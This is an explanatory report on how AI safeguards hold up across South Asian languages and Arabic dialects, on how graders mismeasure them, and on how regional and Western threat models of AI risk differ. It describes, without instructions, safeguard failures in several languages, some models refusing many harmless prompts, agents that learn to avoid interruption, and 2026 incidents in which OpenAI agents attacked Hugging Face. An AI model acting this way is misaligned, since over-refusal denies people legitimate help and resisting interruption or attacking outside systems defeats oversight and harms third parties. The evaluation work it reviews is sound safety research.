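Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples of such requests with good answers. They rarely do this in languages other than English, and then only in a handful with plenty of digital text, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The model therefore has to apply in Tamil what it learned in English. It often does, because the way it represents meaning is partly independent of language, but developers haven't trained it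 to do so reliably.

A second explanation is that models split words in some languages into more pieces, called tokens. A common English word is often one token, while a Bengali or Tamil word may take several. Each smaller piece carries less meaning, so the model may find it harder to recognise a dangerous request. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) found that two multilingual tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) could process all twelve of their languages without any unknown symbols. But the ten models they tested do not use those tokenizers, so the check reveals little about how those models process Odia or Nepali.

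People also write Urdu in Roman letters, put English words into Hindi sentences, or use dialects that rarely appear in formal writing. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) collected 24,051 Arabic prompts and trained a filter to separate the safe ones from the unsafe. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the filter scored 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic and 0.85 for Moroccan. The collection had slightly more Moroccan prompts than Egyptian ones, so a shortage of Moroccan examples in it doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suspect that the underlying model's original training included too little North African Arabic.

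The last explanation is that the measurement is faulty. 60,000 answers are too many to grade by hand, so researchers usually have another AI model grade them. If that model is weaker in Telugu, its scores may show a gap that isn't real or hide a real one.

### Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu

The largest test of AI safeguards in South Asian languages is *IndicSafe*. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, who work for Oracle in the United States, had a team write 500 prompts in English about subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health. A quarter of the prompts were harmless. Native speakers translated them into twelve languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Urdu and Nepali, and ten models answered all 6,000 translations.

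The grader, GPT-4o, marked 18.7% of the answers unsafe. The rate varied widely by model, from 1.0% for Grok-3 and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 20.7% for GPT-4o Mini and 49.5% for Qwen 1.5, a small model. These rates are averages over the twelve languages, so they don't show how much worse the models did than in English. But they do suggest that for someone in Chennai who wants a safe chatbot, the choice of model matters more than whether they use it in Tamil.

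Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's headline result sounds much worse, partly because it uses a very demanding standard. A model's answers to the same prompt had to get the same label in all twelve languages, which happened only 12.8% of the time. If a model's answer got its usual label 85% of the time, independently in each language, all twelve would match in 0.85¹² of cases, or about 14%. The grader also had separate labels for a safe answer and a refusal, so a model that answered safely in Hindi and refused in Odia counted as inconsistent.

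Inconsistent safeguards also harm people when a model refuses harmless requests. Mistral's 7B model refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford compared safeguards in other languages directly with those in English. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly small or fast versions, on 315 prompts in each of ten languages, including Bengali and Arabic. They ran the models in 61 configurations with different settings and repeated each prompt ten times, collecting 1.9 million answers.

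They wanted to know why a model fails as well as how often, so they fitted an equation of the kind that examiners use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a question:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is how safely the model behaves in general, and δ is how much that changes in a particular language. Three terms measure difficulty, with β for how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English, γ for how hard the language is overall, and τ for any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor α measures how well the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability.

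English was the language with the most failures for 22 of the 61 configurations. Sixteen of those 22 were versions of Grok, so the count overstates how many different models fit this pattern, but at standard settings English still had the most failures for 6 of the 16 models. Claude and GPT models were on average safer in English, consistent with the usual claim that safeguards work better in English. But Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

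Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok was giving useless answers that looked safe because it did not understand the Bengali, and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of its answers. They also found the reversal in 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of prompts, although with fewer Grok models and more GPT ones. They do not know what causes the reversal.

xAI's models came out best in one of these studies and worst in the other. They were different versions facing different prompts, but a ministry choosing a model on the strength of a single safety ranking should find this uncomfortable.

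### Urdu

In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt and Khosla (2026) tested moderation rather than refusal. They asked five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1, to label texts as hateful or normal in the original Urdu and in English translation. Depending on the model, 2.4% to 9.9% of the texts were labelled normal in Urdu but hateful in English. Counting changes in either direction, labels differed for 15.9% of texts with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31.6% with Qwen 2.5. Pakistani developers often build on Qwen and Llama, so the weaker results matter more in Pakistan than those models' market share in the United States would suggest.

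*Pak3H* (2026), a benchmark that adapts existing English prompts to Pakistani life, shows a larger gap. An automated classifier flagged 74.1% of answers as unsafe in English and 88.7% in Urdu, so the model has hardly any working safeguards even in English. The adapted prompts also cover sectarian and clan tensions, so the gap of 14.6 points combines the effects of language and culture. Measuring both together is reasonable, since Pakistanis will ask about Pakistan, but translating more safety data into Urdu would probably close only part of the gap.

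### Arabic in Morocco and Egypt

*SalamahBench* has 8,270 harmful prompts, each in Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. Abdelnasser and colleagues tested three Arabic models on all of them. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers across eleven kinds of harm, counting borderline answers as unsafe. Brackets show the change from Standard Arabic in percentage points, with its margin of error.

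| Model | Standard Arabic | Moroccan | Egyptian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 8.3% (+0.9 ± 1.2) | 5.8% (−1.6 ± 1.1) |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.5% (+1.1 ± 1.5) | 12.9% (+1.5 ± 1.4) |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 25.9% (+4.4 ± 1.7) | 24.8% (+3.3 ± 1.5) |

Only Karnak is clearly less safe in both dialects than in Standard Arabic, and ALLaM is slightly safer in Egyptian. These results don't measure the gap with English. An AI model translated the prompts into the dialects, and native speakers checked only 120 of the Egyptian ones, so the wording may well differ from what a Moroccan teenager would use.

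Zaghouani and colleagues used prompts written by native Arabic speakers, including some in Egyptian, Moroccan and Algerian Arabic but none in Tunisian. They sent 500 harmful prompts to seven models. GPT-4o Mini gave unsafe answers to 4.6% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.6% and Qwen3.6-plus to 0.2%. These are low rates for any language.

### When the grader is wrong

The low rates are probably somewhat underestimated, because the AI grader tended to mark unsafe answers as safe. A person who regraded 242 of the answers in Zaghouani and colleagues' test agreed with the grader on 77.7% of them.

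Tests can also overstate how often safeguards fail. One well-known finding, from a test of about 5,800 Arabic prompts, was that models are far more vulnerable in Arabic than in English. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic models, reports that the models' developers reran the test and had people check a random sample of answers. The AI grader, GPT-4o, had often marked safe answers as unsafe, which partly explains the original finding. The developers changed one of the grader's instructions to fix this.

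*SalamahBench* shows that a model's measured failure rate can depend heavily on which classifier grades its answers. Abdelnasser and colleagues had three safety classifiers grade the same answers from Karnak, and got failure rates of 19.8%, 8.8% and 0.8%. The lowest rate came from PolyGuard, which caught only 6.7% of the answers that people had judged unsafe. A developer who relied on PolyGuard alone could have called Karnak the safest of the three models.

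In *Pak3H*, the classifier's labels matched people's on 88% of Urdu texts and 92% of English ones. Errors on the other 12% of Urdu texts could still account for much of a 15-point gap if most of them were in the same direction.

### The safety institutes' joint test

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by the international network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Telugu was the only South Asian language tested, and Arabic was not included. No institute from South Asia or North Africa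 took part.

People, rather than an AI model, made the final judgment on whether each answer was acceptable. On average, they accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The acceptance rate in every other language was within about 10 to 15% of the rate in English. On privacy, English did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

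For Telugu, the AI grader disagreed with the human annotators on 15.0% of answers, one of the highest rates in the exercise. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. Some Telugu answers were nonsense that would not help anyone, including a criminal. For example, when asked whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's father, one model described an invented film career and then drifted into English.

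A later exercise by the network tested agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports Hindi pass rates of 48% for one model and 26% for another on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The agents mostly understood the Hindi, but one failed its task because it translated Hindi names into English. These pass rates are poor, but by themselves they do not show that the language was the cause.

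### How large is a gap, and how certain?

Grok gave safe answers, mostly refusals, to 78.0% of harmful prompts in English and 87.7% in Bengali, a difference of 9.7 percentage points.

The test used 315 prompts in each language, and another 315 would have given slightly different results. If each prompt is an independent draw, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.780 × 0.220 / 315 + 0.877 × 0.123 / 315) ≈ 0.058

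or 5.8 points. The true gap is therefore probably between 3.9 and 15.5 points. (Using all the repeated answers as the sample size would shrink the margin to about half a point, which is far too optimistic, because asking the same question 160 times doesn't reveal how the model handles a different one. On the other hand, the prompts in the two languages are translations of each other, which probably makes the real margin somewhat smaller than 5.8.)

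If Grok received a million harmful requests in each language, it would answer about 97,000 more unsafely in English (plausible range 39,000 to 155,000). Most requests are not harmful. If one in a thousand is, a million requests in each language would produce about 97 more unsafe answers in English.

By the same arithmetic, a test can easily miss a gap between languages. If a model's measured failure rate is 3% in both languages, 315 prompts in each give a margin of about 2.7 points on the difference. The model could fail nearly twice as often in Bengali without the test detecting it. When a company reports "no significant difference" between languages, the number of prompts is the first thing to check.

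### When the meaning gets lost

Nearly all of these tests count unsafe answers to harmful requests, so they would miss Rachel Sibande's example of the woman in Malawi who says her waters have broken, in words that translate literally as "throwing away water". Her request is harmless, and if a model replied with friendly advice about saving water, a typical grader would mark the answer safe because it contains nothing offensive or illegal.

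Finding such errors requires a different test, in which native speakers describe emergencies as patients would and a midwife or doctor judges whether the answer sends the patient to a clinic. Nobody seems to have counted how often such errors happen in Bhojpuri or Darija. The danger is plausible, though, because people everywhere use idioms for bodies and illness.

Mistranslation also makes the tests less reliable. Native speakers who checked prompts for Zhang and colleagues found that "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", so replies to that prompt are weak evidence of whether a model would help someone steal a car. The checkers rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, the extra difficulty of a prompt in another language, but it produced some of the most extreme cases. Others came from perfectly translated prompts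 that mentioned things like American social security numbers, which mean little to someone in Bangladesh.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Stronger models do better on most of these tests. In *IndicSafe*, the small Mistral and Qwen models gave unsafe answers nearly half the time, while Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 stayed near 5% or below. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern for child safety. Weaker models' scores fell substantially in Urdu, smaller models' scores fell more mildly in Hindi, and stronger models held up better. The weak models also did worse on harmless questions in Urdu, which suggests that they were bad at Urdu in general and that this weakened their safeguards too. If so, improving a model's Urdu should also improve its safeguards in that language without much special effort.

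But newer models are not always safer. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest failure rate of Google's models, 11.8% across all ten languages at its riskiest setting, and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest, 3.5%. Claude 3 Haiku also did better than the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the models named in these tests is among the most capable as of December 2026, so it is unknown whether the gap has closed in the most capable models. AI companies agreed in New Delhi in February to strengthen multilingual testing, and their results could settle the question if they publish them by language.

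Many people in these countries will not be using the best model. A clinic or start-up with little money is likely to choose a small open-weight model that is cheap to run, and these models have the widest gaps in safeguards between languages.

### Everyday harm or catastrophic misuse?

Most of the evidence concerns everyday harm such as hate speech, fraud, self-harm and bad medical advice. Tests of whether models help with biological weapons or serious hacking are especially concentrated in English, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum also says it is unclear whether the model or the filter fails when a system is less safe in another language.

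There is some reason to think the results for everyday requests also apply to more dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues found that models which refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse the others, which is consistent with a single mechanism producing most refusals. If that mechanism is weaker in Bengali for theft, it may also be weaker for weapons. The extra difficulty in other languages was greatest for physical harms, including theft and weapons, and smaller for abstract ones such as discrimination. However, the evidence for a single mechanism was only borderline in their second set of prompts, and companies may protect against biological misuse with dedicated filters that these tests did not examine.

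ALLaM is a counterexample. Its failure rate on prompts about weapons of mass destruction was 19.5% in Standard Arabic and averaged 11.4% in the five dialects.

A model that fails to refuse may also fail to give useful help. The Frontier Model Forum recommends measuring how much further a person gets with the model than with a web search in the same language. A garbled Telugu answer would not help an attacker do anything new. The risk is greater when a model writes excellent Telugu but has learned to refuse mainly in English, so it could grow for a while as models improve. The harm would also reach people who don't speak Telugu, since pathogens and malware spread regardless of the language used to request them.

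The risk from an answer also depends on local conditions. An answer that adds little risk where biological materials are strictly controlled may provide real assistance where they are not. In Bangladesh, for example, judging this requires someone who is fluent in Bengali, knows microbiology and understands how the country's laboratories work. Such people are scarce, and American export controls may prevent a company from showing them the test questions.

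## How do these threat models differ from those of Western alignment research?

Western alignment researchers usually start with harm from a model that does something nobody intended, and they look first to its developer for a remedy. Researchers and officials in South Asia and North Africa more often start with harm from a police force, a careless ministry or a foreign supplier, and they look to their own government. The two groups disagree much less about which harms are real, and since July 2026 both have been writing about the same runaway agents.

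### Nine threat models side by side

The best-known Western statement of the danger is a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It called for treating the "risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. The sentence leaves out how AI would kill everyone, when, and who should prevent it, which probably made it easier for people who disagree on those points to sign.

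Technical alignment research is more specific. In 2016, for example, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong published work on agents that learn to avoid interruption, which El Mhamdi and Guerraoui later extended.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) cover a much wider range of risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. The panel had 91 members from North America and 76 from Europe, but only 17 from Asia, 6 from the Middle East and 2 from Africa. It therefore mostly represents Western expert opinion, though not all of its members work on alignment.

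India's 2025 guidelines and the *International AI Safety Report* list risks of every kind, so they would fit in nearly any cell of this comparison. The six regional sources below make narrower arguments.

| Source | Where the harm starts | Who gets hurt | When | Who is responsible | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction statement (West, 2023) | Not specified | Everyone | Not specified | Nobody named | Make it a global priority |
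| Orseau and Armstrong (West, 2016) | The model, which learns to avoid interruption | Anyone the agent endangers | Not specified | The designer | A learning rule that interruptions do not distort |
| Saeri and colleagues (mostly West, 2026) | Model, use and owner | Users and the public | By 2030 | Developers and governments | Safeguards in the model; regulation, liability, insurance |
| Ravindran and Joshi (India, 2026) | The owner, under pressure from investors | Outsiders such as Hugging Face | Already | The laboratory and those who finance it | Independent checks, tiered access, mandatory reporting |
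| Mohanty (India, 2026) | The model's errors, multiplied by use | Customers, then society | By the end of 2027 | Developers and large deployers | Voluntary commitments with outside verification; traceable agents |
| Khan (Pakistan, 2025) | Use by the state | Protesters, journalists, women | Already | The state | A moratorium on some police tools; people's councils |
| Umer (Pakistan, 2026) | The owner, who can cut off the service | Patients, bank customers | During a political dispute | The supplier, but Pakistan must prepare | Small models that run locally |
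| Seghrouchni (Morocco, 2026) | Several agents acting together | People who rely on public services | As ministries adopt agents | Unsettled | Liability rules that nobody has written yet |
| Rahhou (Morocco, 2026) | Use by an individual | The person whose voice, picture or data someone takes | Already | The user | A law on permitted and forbidden uses |

Deciding where the harm starts takes the most judgement. OpenAI's agents obviously misbehaved, but Ravindran and Joshi trace the misbehaviour to what the company had promised its investors, so their threat model starts with the owner. Umer's also starts with the owner, because a supplier could cut off a hospital even if the model worked perfectly. Mohanty and Seghrouchni start with the model, or with several models working together, but their threat models require only ordinary error. None of the six regional threat models requires an AI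 system with goals of its own.

Orseau and Armstrong's "Safely Interruptible Agents" describes an agent that resists interruption only because interruption would lower its score, which isn't scheming, strictly speaking. So even this classic piece of alignment research doesn't fit the popular contrast between Westerners who fear scheming machines and everyone else, who worries about real-life problems.

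The regional sources are usually more specific about victims. Saeri's panel agrees with them in general terms, rating users and the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all 24 risks, and the companies that supply chips and cloud computing as the least vulnerable. But it rated "the public" as a single group, which includes both a pensioner in London and a woman in Swat whose neighbours share a faked picture of her.

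The two sides differ less over the timing of harm than critics of alignment research suggest. The panel estimated harm up to the end of 2030, and Mohanty's forecast ends in 2027. Khan and Rahhou deal with harms that people already suffer, and the investigators at METR and Redwood Research have done the same since July.

The largest disagreement is about responsibility. For nearly every risk, the panel rated developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible, and it gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar ratings. Rahhou puts the duty on the user and exempts the developer. Khan is most suspicious of the state, which the panel counts on for protection. Seghrouchni leaves the question open because her main argument is that it is hard to answer. Jurisdiction explains part of the disagreement, since Moroccan courts have little power over a company in San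 Francisco.

Orseau and Armstrong propose a formula as a remedy, while most of the others propose a rule or an institution. Saeri and colleagues doubt that voluntary action by developers will be enough, because a company that slows down to make its model safer bears the cost alone while everyone shares the benefit. Ravindran and Joshi make much the same argument about OpenAI and its investors.

Nine sources are too few to measure a difference between regions. For example, if Javaid Laghari's article replaced Umer's, the table would have a row about extinction for Pakistan.

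### A study of African policy documents

Iluobe and Selvan's *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, published in July 2026, compares government documents more systematically. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026 by ten African governments and the African Union. They also read the Union's AI strategy and the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries (twelve, according to their introduction).

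These threat models divide AI safety into "proximate" and "structural" safety. Proximate safety deals with near-term harm from systems already in use, such as disinformation, surveillance, biased decisions and cybercrime. Structural safety deals with longer-term dangers that are harder to reverse, including a few states or companies gaining too much power, weaker democratic control, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

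Iluobe and Selvan read every document in full and scored it by hand, because they judged the collection too small and too varied to sort by topic with software. They rated each strategy on its tone (enthusiastic, instrumental or cautious), its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and the detail of its implementation plans. They sorted the speeches into "Development Champions", which focus mostly on growth, "Governance Advocates", which stress ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers", which do some of both.

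Every strategy scored high on development, while safety scores ranged from low to high. Governments that discussed risks nearly always discussed proximate ones, and structural concerns were "largely absent". Iluobe and Selvan think the reasons are partly practical. Disinformation and privacy breaches have identifiable victims and fit the powers that regulators already have, whereas a minister can't easily turn "concentration of power" into a bill.

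The collection includes material from Morocco and Egypt but none from Tunisia or Algeria. Morocco's strategy and speeches both got a cautious rating for tone and a high rating for safety, and Iluobe and Selvan write that Morocco has emphasised the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country. Egypt's strategy got an enthusiastic rating for tone and a low rating for safety, and the collection has no Egyptian speeches.

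These ratings have some limitations. Egypt's 2023 charter contains safeguards that a rating of the strategy alone would not reflect, and Morocco's high rating predates Rahhou's plans for a law. Iluobe and Selvan also left out some material because of language, which is a larger problem for countries that publish in Arabic and French. They do not report how often two readers agreed on a rating.

The finding about structural risks is more convincing for loss of control than for dependence. Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, which sound like structural concerns by Iluobe and Selvan's own definition. Morocco's budget plans for 2027 explicitly mention technological dependence.

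The result may not hold for South Asia. India's guidelines briefly mention both loss of control and disruption of the AI supply chain, so they would probably score better on structural risks than most of the African strategies. Pakistan's policy is almost entirely about proximate risks, apart from its undefined clause on evaluating "advanced models". These two documents can't show what the governments of Bangladesh, Sri Lanka or Nepal think.

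### How worried are researchers and the public?

How concerned AI researchers appear to be about existential risk depends heavily on what they are asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Half of those asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" put it at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%.

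These results are compatible, because a researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about something more likely. Each method is also biased. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Asking for only one worry leaves out what people would have put second.

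Neither survey shows how Indian researchers compare with American ones. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 25% of respondents worked in the United States and 11% in Britain. Another 714 worked in low- and middle-income countries, about 430 of them in China or India. China had 8% of respondents, or somewhat more than 300 people, so roughly 100 worked in India. O'Donovan and colleagues give no results by country. They surveyed people only in English, two years before the agent incidents.

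The Indian public appears much less worried about AI than the American public. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports a survey of 28,333 adults outside the United States and a separate American sample. Respondents said whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In India 19% were more concerned, compared with half of Americans, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). In Britain 47% of women and 32% of men were more concerned. YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets* reports a similar pattern for 2025. In that survey, 26% of Americans and 25% of Britons chose "concerned", while 30% of Indians chose "excited".

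Low concern in India may partly reflect low awareness of AI. Tangermann reports in *Désabusé et Méfiant* that only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of people in rich countries. Pew found that in several countries, people who knew less about AI were less likely to answer the question, which lowers the percentages for both concern and excitement.

People can also both trust AI and worry about it. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study with the University of Melbourne, covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies 57% trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. The figure was 71% in Egypt and 42% in Britain, according to Middle East AI News' *Middle East workers embrace AI revolution*. In India, 76% were confident in AI, but 78% were concerned about bad outcomes, according to Daily Excelsior's *India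 leads global peers in AI trust*. The worldwide figure for concern was similar, at four in five.

The samples in emerging economies probably overrepresent educated people with good internet connections. KPMG reports that 80% of people in these economies use AI regularly, which can hardly be true of their whole populations. MEA Tech Watch's *Most Moroccans Still Unfamiliar With AI Despite Fast Digital Growth* (2025) reports that 61.4% of Moroccans did not know what AI was when the country's telecoms regulator surveyed 5,760 households in early 2025, though that survey measured knowledge of AI rather than worry about it. For Pakistan, the Digital Rights Foundation drew on 60 volunteers rather than a national sample.

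An older poll suggests the opposite. The 2021 World Risk Poll asked whether AI would "mostly HELP or mostly HARM people in this country in the next 20 years". People in lower-income countries were the most wary, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*. ChatGPT's release the following year may have changed minds, but the questions also differ. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot today can still expect AI to harm their country over the next two decades.

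More recent polls don't settle the matter. In a 2026 survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries, nearly 80% expected AI to improve education, its organisers wrote in Stuff. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that in June 2026, just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Britain and the United States, ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years. That figure combines all the countries, so it doesn't show whether Indians still worry less. Asking people in Delhi, Lahore, Cairo and Casablanca the same question as Americans, in their own languages, would be more useful than comparing these polls.

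### What might explain the differences?

One explanation is that people prioritize the harms they live with. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of AI researchers provides some evidence for this, since 8% of the women worried most about bias, compared with 4% of the men. This explanation also fits the Pakistani focus groups, whose participants described in detail how deepfakes hurt women they knew about.

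But exposure doesn't explain how worried a whole country is. KPMG found similar concerns about harm across rich and poor countries. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People who have experienced discrimination have stronger views on AI* reports that, in the World Risk Poll, 35% of people who had experienced discrimination expected AI mostly to help and 35% expected it mostly to harm, compared with 33% and 32% of everyone else. So people who had experienced discrimination were slightly more likely to have an opinion, in either direction. (The foundation's overall figures, 39% and 28%, can't be an average of these two groups, so it must have counted them differently.) Exposure probably affects which harms a rights group investigates more than it affects how frightened the public is.

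Distance from the laboratories could matter too, because it is hard for people to worry about failures they haven't heard of. The best regional evidence for this is Ravindran's change of mind after the details of the July break-in came out. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found that the AI experts who knew least about the field's safety concepts were the least concerned about catastrophe. The link could run the other way, though, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

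China is a problem for this explanation. Chinese companies build frontier models, yet in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers who know the Chinese field described widespread scepticism there about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. A Chinese professor said the country's AI companies mostly wanted to make money from applications. Several interviewees reported similar scepticism in Germany and Britain and contrasted it with Silicon Valley. The interviews are too few to rank countries, but they suggest that the culture around the San Francisco laboratories matters as well as access to their models.

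Many critics of Western AI safety point to colonial history. Okolo writes that current safety work mainly serves institutions in rich countries, and one contributor to her series argues that the debate in Oceania rests on "colonial misconceptions". According to United Nations University's *Learning from the Global Majority*, participants at a 2025 workshop in Brussels complained that a handful of companies and countries impose technologies and values on communities without consulting them. Few participants in the series or the workshop came from South Asia or North Africa.

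In those two regions, officials and researchers talk much more about dependence than about colonial rule. S. Krishnan in India, Umer in Pakistan and Morocco's budget planners all name dependence themselves, so it has the most direct support of the four explanations. There is less evidence for colonial memory. European governments, including several that once ran empires, also worry about relying on American cloud companies. KPMG found that people in emerging economies generally had more confidence in big technology companies than people in rich countries did. If colonial memory made people distrust foreign technology, one would expect people in India and Egypt to have less confidence in these companies. Nepal was never a colony, so a good account of its government's fears would help test the colonial explanation.

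Funding is the hardest explanation to judge, because almost everyone has a funder or business interest that could have influenced their work. The white paper *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* received Canadian and British development money, and the British government paid for BASIC's work on India and Pakistan. AI Safety Nepal sought donations on Manifund, and OCP helps pay for AI Movement in Morocco. On the Western side, Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for Saeri and colleagues' study, and KPMG sells advice on adopting AI. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey that asked about extinction.

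None of this shows that a funder changed anyone's conclusions. A funder's nationality also doesn't predict the threat model very well. Britain's development budget supported an African agenda that is mostly about immediate harms, while another part of the same government pays for tests of dangerous capabilities. The grant's purpose probably matters more, since a development programme will look for projects on health and farming.

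Researchers can also pick up ideas without receiving a grant. Iluobe and Selvan thank people they met at an effective altruism conference in London. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it has long supported alignment research. "Cause prioritisation" is the movement's term. Their concern that African governments neglect structural risks is consistent with that background, though it could be correct.

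### Shared worries and divided regions

Both sides agree most clearly about cyberattacks. When Saeri and colleagues asked panel members to choose their top three concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk. In Morocco, AI overtook cloud computing as organisations' main cybersecurity worry in 2025, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AI Emerges as Top Cybersecurity Concern for Moroccan Organizations, Ausimètre Report Finds* (2025). One in three companies said using AI had given attackers more ways in. Pakistan's ministry and India's finance minister have also named cyberattacks as a risk.

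The everyday worries are also similar. When given a list of possible harms, both the AI researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey and the British public put disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime at the top. Respondents to the Digital Rights Foundation's survey in Pakistan gave similar answers. Fraud hardly appears when researchers name a single worry (0.9%), but it is on nearly all the longer lists, including those from the *International AI Safety Report* and India's finance ministry.

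Both lists also include concentration of power. Saeri's panel put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 18% if nobody took further precautions, where a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. But people mean different things by concentration of power. Some Western researchers fear that a small group could use AI to seize a state, while Umer fears that a supplier could switch off a hospital's software. Limits on how a company uses its own models might prevent a coup, but they would not protect the hospital unless they also guaranteed its service.

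Agreement about AI agents is more recent, as Mohanty, Seghrouchni and METR's investigators all took up the subject in 2026. Jobs are another shared concern. Fes News' *Morocco faces the AI challenge* (2026) reports a think tank's estimate that AI could affect 1.5 million Moroccan jobs by 2030, with call centres among the most exposed. Saeri's panel listed inequality and unemployment among the five risks it judged to have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe even if governments and companies take sensible precautions.

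Westerners disagree with each other about AI risk about as much as they disagree with anyone else. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about the risk of extinction from AI. A year later, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it. The AI Now Institute in New York focuses more on the power of the AI industry. In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an essay for the institute, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) call for a "people-centered alternative" to what governments and AI companies have been offering at the summits.

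Pakistanis disagree about extinction risk. Laghari takes estimates of it seriously, while Hussain suspects a publicity campaign. Arab Digital Economy's *'Artificial Intelligence Gap' in Morocco* reports that civil society groups there use AI widely but have no legal framework to protect them. Some Moroccans therefore want more legal protection than their minister is offering. On responsibility, Ravindran and Joshi differ less from Saeri's mostly Western panel than Seghrouchni does from her successor, Rahhou.

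## Should countries that build no frontier models worry about losing control of AI?

Countries that build no frontier models have reason to worry about losing control of AI, because the agent incidents of 2026 harmed organisations that had no part in building the models. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about how much a poor country should spend on it. Most of those who have argued about this at length study sub-Saharan Africa or the Pacific, or work at European universities. Their reasoning may apply in Bangladesh or Morocco even where their statistics don't.

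### The case for putting it last

If Pakistan's IT ministry can afford only one new team, that team should, on the evidence so far, work on faked pictures and fraud. Faked pictures already harm women in Swat, and criminals already use AI for fraud. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 killed nobody, and the people who could have stopped them worked for OpenAI.

Iluobe and Selvan quote several people who put basic needs first, including the Nigerian banker Tony Elumelu, who said Africa should not even talk about AI while it lacks common access to electricity. They also describe a milder view, in which safety is a luxury good that governments fund after schools and clinics. They reply that the most important risks, such as disinformation and surveillance, are already here, and that technology companies help decide what governments treat as urgent. This is a good reply to Elumelu,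 but it gives little reason to prioritize loss of control, because someone who would rather spend the money on countering deepfakes could accept all of it.

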